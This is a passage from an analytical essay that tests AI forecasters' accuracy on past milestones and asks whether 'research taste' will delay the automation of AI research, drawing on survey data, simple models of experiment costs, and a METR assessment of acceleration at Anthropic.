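A single milestone reached early is weak evidence against a forecast. If a problem had the same chance of being solved every year and a median wait of 27 years, it would still have a 7% chance of being solved within three. Several early milestones are better evidence, but they aren't independent tests, because the same few advances in AI produced nearly all of them.

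Forecasters have also underestimated AI on problems with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though it took only five correct answers out of 15, so luck could have played a part. Earlier work by the institute found similar underestimates on three other benchmarks, including MMLU. The error about mathematics may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect slow progress.

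The tendency isn't universal. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made predictions for 2025 were, as a group, about right on benchmarks but expected too little revenue growth. Those predictions covered only one year, so they had far less time to go wrong than 30-year forecasts do.

### Was the order right?

A forecast can get the dates wrong and still put tasks in the right order, and the claim about invention depends only on the order. We can check the order of the eight milestones from 2016 because the same survey covered them all. They form 28 pairs, and the forecast was right about a pair if the task that respondents expected sooner also arrived sooner.

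Four of the 28 pairs can't be scored. Laundry, telephone banking and the best-seller are all still open, so the three pairs among them have no outcome yet, and telephone banking had the same forecast as the sorting program. The respondents ordered 15 of the other 24 pairs correctly, while guessing would get 12 right on average. A random order would do at least as well about one time in four.

All nine errors involve a task that AI has not yet completed. For example, respondents forecast an earlier date for laundry than for the sorting program, the essay, the Putnam and the theorems, but AI mastered those four first. The five tasks that AI has completed came in the order respondents expected: poker, sorting, the essay, the Putnam, then the theorems. A defender of the claim can fairly point out that the theorems, the only one of the five tasks that requires a new result, came last.

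The same pairs can test simpler rules. "Tasks that produce something new come last" is right in 8 of the 10 pairs it applies to, and "tasks that are easy to check come first" is right in 10 of 13, so the two rules do about equally well on these eight milestones. When the wiring, the long-unsolved problem and the Riemann hypothesis are added, the novelty rule's accuracy falls to 16 of 25 pairs and the checking rule's rises to 20 of 25.

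Three extra rows change which rule looks better, and two of the three are mathematical problems that one family of AI systems solved within three months. Single labels also affect the scores. If someone decided that AI had matched human telephone bankers in 2024, the respondents' own score would rise from 15 pairs out of 24 to 18 out of 26. The table is good evidence that the experts misjudged mathematics and laundry, but it is too small to separate the effect of novelty from that of ease of checking.

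A stronger test would cover all 32 milestones from 2016 and use blind judges, like the test suggested for the MIT tasks. The sample would still be small, but nobody could choose milestones to suit a conclusion.

### Research taste as the late barrier

Forecasts about the automation of AI research contain a narrower version of the claim. In these forecasts, research taste, the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, is automated late.

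The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, separates coding from research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, in its model of AI progress. In the model, AI speeds up coding first. Once code is easy to produce, computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and further gains depend on choosing better ones. The group uses AI's past progress on a range of measures to estimate how fast its taste will improve. It also assumes that ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones.

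METR's simpler model tracks the share of AI research work that machines can do, with no separate stage for taste. If AI does 90% of the work at negligible cost, the staff can focus on the remaining tenth and get ten times as much done. At 99%, they get a hundred times as much done. But if taste makes up 5% of the work and only people can do it, output can't rise more than 20-fold, however good AI becomes at the rest.

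The models' different assumptions about taste change their forecasts a great deal. Suppose a laboratory's progress equals the number of experiments it runs times their average value, and automated coding triples the number of experiments before computing power becomes the limit.

*If taste is a separate barrier*, progress reaches three times its old rate and stays there until AI can choose experiments as well as the best researchers. Full automation then arrives once AI has mastered both coding and taste. If AI masters coding in 2028 and taste in 2036, a two-year delay in coding would not change that date.

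Some evidence supports this assumption. In the studies of research ideas described earlier, experts rated AI proposals highly, but AI ideas lost more appeal than human ones once someone carried them out. Models also produced more varied ideas without getting better at finding the promising ones.

If taste improves along with other skills, there is no plateau. Suppose better taste raises the average value of an experiment by 20% every six months. After three years that value has roughly tripled, and a laboratory that also runs three times as many experiments makes progress about nine times as fast. The speedup would be gradual, with no noticeable jump. Easier coding could even help taste improve faster, because researchers who run more experiments get more of the feedback that develops taste.

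*If cheap experiments can replace taste*, the date of automation depends on what an experiment costs. Suppose one in five of an expert's experiments succeeds, compared with one in 50 of an AI's, and the expert's time costs $45,000 per success. The AI needs 45 more experiments for each success, so it is cheaper once an experiment costs less than $1,000. If experiments cost $16,000 now and the price halves every year, that takes four years even if the AI's taste doesn't improve. If the AI also improves to one success in ten, it needs only five extra experiments, and the threshold rises to $9,000, which the price falls below within a year.

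The last assumption describes how AI came to prove theorems much sooner than experts expected. A system can try hundreds of bad ideas if a checker rejects them quickly, whereas the experts may have supposed that it would need a mathematician's sense of which ideas are promising. Andrej Karpathy's agent improved the training of a small language model in the same way. This method is harder to use on large models, because a training run can cost millions of dollars and a change that helps a small model may not help a big one.

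In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Because the definition covers every such occupation, the date depends on the last one in which AI surpasses professionals. Someone who thinks taste is a separate barrier will therefore choose a late year even if they expect AI to master almost everything else soon. The same panel expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters).

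One way around this is to ask forecasters what would follow if AI did catch up. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. In the example above, automating coding alone makes progress exactly three times as fast, so exceeding that would require better experiments as well as more of them. The answer therefore depends on whether the tasks in the question include choosing what to work on.

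### A doubling on well-specified tasks

The best recent measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

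If that is right, AI is already speeding up AI research, many decades before the 2016 respondents expected it to be able to replace them. But in a well-specified task, somebody has already decided what to do and how to judge the result, so the measurement covers the kind of work that needs the least taste from the model. It doesn't show whether the people and systems behind the models are choosing better experiments or only running more of them.

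All three assumptions about taste can explain a doubling. Anthropic's researchers may still choose every experiment while AI writes the code, in which case the gains will level off when computing power runs short. AI may have begun to choose some of the experiments well. Or the lab may be running so many small trials that the quality of each choice matters less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

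A laboratory could compare the research taste of its senior researchers and its best model by giving both the same computing budget, letting each choose which experiments to run, and using the same AI to write the code for both. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gap in successes per experiment was closing as fast as the gap in coding had. If the gap stayed the same while coding improved, that would support the AI Futures Project's separate treatment of taste. If the gap stayed the same but the model caught up whenever both sides had ten times the budget, the extra trials would be making up for its weaker taste.
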